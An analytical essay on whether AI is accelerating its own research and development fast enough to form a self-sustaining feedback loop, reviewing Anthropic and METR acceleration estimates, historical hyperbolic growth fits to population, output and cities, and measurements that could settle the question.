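Most of the direct evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) summarises a paper by Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others. Anthropic reports that its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only general supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI claimed in September that its systems regularly completed research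 tasks that would take its staff days.

Neither figure measures the feedback loop. If AI takes over the easiest quarter of research tasks and people do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a third, assuming people had spent equal time on each task. The speedup is much smaller if the automated tasks had taken little time. The reported share would also rise if staff delegated tasks to AI that they would previously have considered not worth doing.

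Output figures have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A discussion of an analysis by Kwa explains why this figure alone is weak evidence about research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every line needed a fixed amount of other work, their output could only double even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise therefore means that other work per line has fallen. Engineers may, for example, be testing many more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa built a model to infer from the code figure how much research had sped up, but others at METR disagree with its assumptions.

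*When AI builds itself* also compared Claude's research decisions with those of people. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This measure is closer to the quantity used in the research equation, because choosing experiments well saves compute as well as labour, but the company again ran the test itself.

AI systems contribute less when they work alone. In METR's speedrun experiment, six models could each spend up to $10,000 improving an already highly optimised training program, but made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI researcher to a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only the low-hanging ones. In this model, progress speeds up until the robot has picked every apple within reach, and resumes only when a taller robot arrives.

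A loop can also stall if AI improves only some parts of the software. Suppose a training run has two stages of equal cost. Making one ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the total by half. Further progress then depends entirely on the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, which look like a self-sustaining loop while they last.

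### From less than twofold to about twofold

Anthropic has committed to watching for when AI doubles the pace of its progress. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

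In its next report, in August, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

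The estimates then rose. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times, according to Infobae. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave 1.9 times. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes unreleased models.

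The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 estimate is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

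METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mainly helped human researchers and seldom made progress alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would put the gain per index point above the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher. But the figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, and they describe individual productivity rather than the company's research effort.

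METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

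### A faster pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

Even if the pace has doubled and AI is the main cause, p could still be below 1. Suppose that λ = β = 1, that outside effort triples every year, and that software has been growing at its steady rate. AI might then raise research effort just once, by a factor of 3.5, or a loop might start in which every further gain in software raises research effort. The table shows the average pace of software progress in each following year, compared with the old pace.

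| What changes | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 3.5-fold rise in effort | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Loop of strength 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Loop of strength 1 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 16 | no limit |

The single rise and the loop of strength 1 give nearly the same results in the first year but differ more than fourfold in the second. The speedup from the single rise fades because ideas get harder to find at the new, faster pace. The loop of strength 0.5 doubles the pace permanently, since steady growth is 1/(1 − strength) times as fast as without a loop. That growth still depends on increasing effort from outside. If staff and compute stopped growing, p would be 0.5 and progress would slow to a power law.

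METR's estimate covers about one year, which is too short a period to distinguish these cases. The real changes were also less abrupt than those in the table. A capability index rises with training compute as well as software, so a given acceleration in software would produce a smaller acceleration in the index.

Measurements of feedback also depend on what counts as the system. Revenue from better models pays for more chips and staff, so some of the outside effort is part of a larger, slower loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that improvements shared between companies can make the industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. Measurements at Anthropic alone could therefore understate the feedback.

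The feedback loop may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without becoming much better at work whose results are hard to check. The research equation would then give p above 1 for software, with little effect on most of the economy.

### Hyperbolic fits to population, output and cities

Researchers have fitted hyperbolas to other systems that seemed to feed on themselves, and some of the predicted dates are close enough to check. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* in 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted world population over two millennia with

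N = 1.79·10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

This corresponds to p of about 2. The table compares the formula with approximate actual populations, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For thirty years after publication, the population was above the curve, so someone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast too low. The error was visible earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in the 1960s at slightly more than 2% a year and then declined. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7% a year, but the population was growing at about 1.8%.

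The usual explanation for the hyperbola is a loop in which more people had more ideas, better technology produced more food, and more food supported more people. The last step stopped working when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but it no longer increased the population.

World output followed a similar path. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The fitted p was about 1.55, and the median date for infinite output was 2047. Growth is already too slow for that date. Without shocks, infinite output in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019, but actual growth was around 3%. At p = 1.55, if growth stays at 3%, the projected singularity stays about 61 years away. Roodman's shocks allow for slow periods, so this counts against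 the date more than against the model.

Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, found that wages, patents and other social outputs rise faster than a city's population, typically as population raised to a power of about 1.15. Doubling the population raises output per person by about 11%. When they put such an exponent into an equation for city growth, the population became infinite in finite time. They argued that resources would run out before then, and that a city could avoid collapse only through major innovations at ever shorter intervals. New York's past growth rates seemed to show such cycles.

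New York has not continued that pattern. It had 7.9 million people in 1950, 8.0 million in 2000 and 8.8 million in 2020. The exponent may also be less general than it seemed. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) tried thousands of ways of drawing city boundaries in England and Wales, and found that most of the quantities they studied rose only in proportion to population. Comparing large and small cities in one year also does not show how a single city changes as it grows.

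For population and output, the hyperbola described a real acceleration that lasted for centuries, then stopped fitting when one link in the feedback loop weakened. No fit to the totals could have revealed the date of that change, but birth data showed it as it happened.

### Measurements that would locate p

For AI, the corresponding links are the effect of software on capability, the effect of capability on research, and the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The table lists observations that would show whether p is above or below 1.

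| Measurement | p above 1 | p below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of software while staff and compute stay constant | rises | falls |
| Gain in research productivity per index point, if λ/β = 1 | above 15% | below 15% |
| Research supplied by AI, compared with the work needed for another 1% of software efficiency | grows faster than the work needed | grows more slowly |

The first is the most direct, but no company is likely to freeze its staff and compute for a year. A chip shortage would come close to such an experiment if outsiders could see how software efficiency changed. The second needs randomised trials in which teams do the same research with models of different strength. Staff estimates cannot replace these trials, because they may be wrong by a factor of two or more and the threshold is a difference of 15%.

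Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to report how much compute they used to train each model since 2024, how much they spend on research staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could also randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute each team gets. This would show whether chips are a bottleneck, but it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Hinton and his co-authors would make some reporting compulsory, including the share of research that is automated, the pace of progress and how research spending is divided.

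Until such data exist, the most informative public figure will be the pace of progress in late 2026 and 2027, measured on a fixed set of tasks, including some whose results are hard to check. If the pace falls back towards its old level while compute keeps growing, that would suggest a one-time gain. If it stays at twice the old pace, that would suggest a loop that still needs outside growth. If it keeps rising although compute and staff grow no faster than before, p may be above 1, but a loop still approaching its limit would look the same for a year or two.
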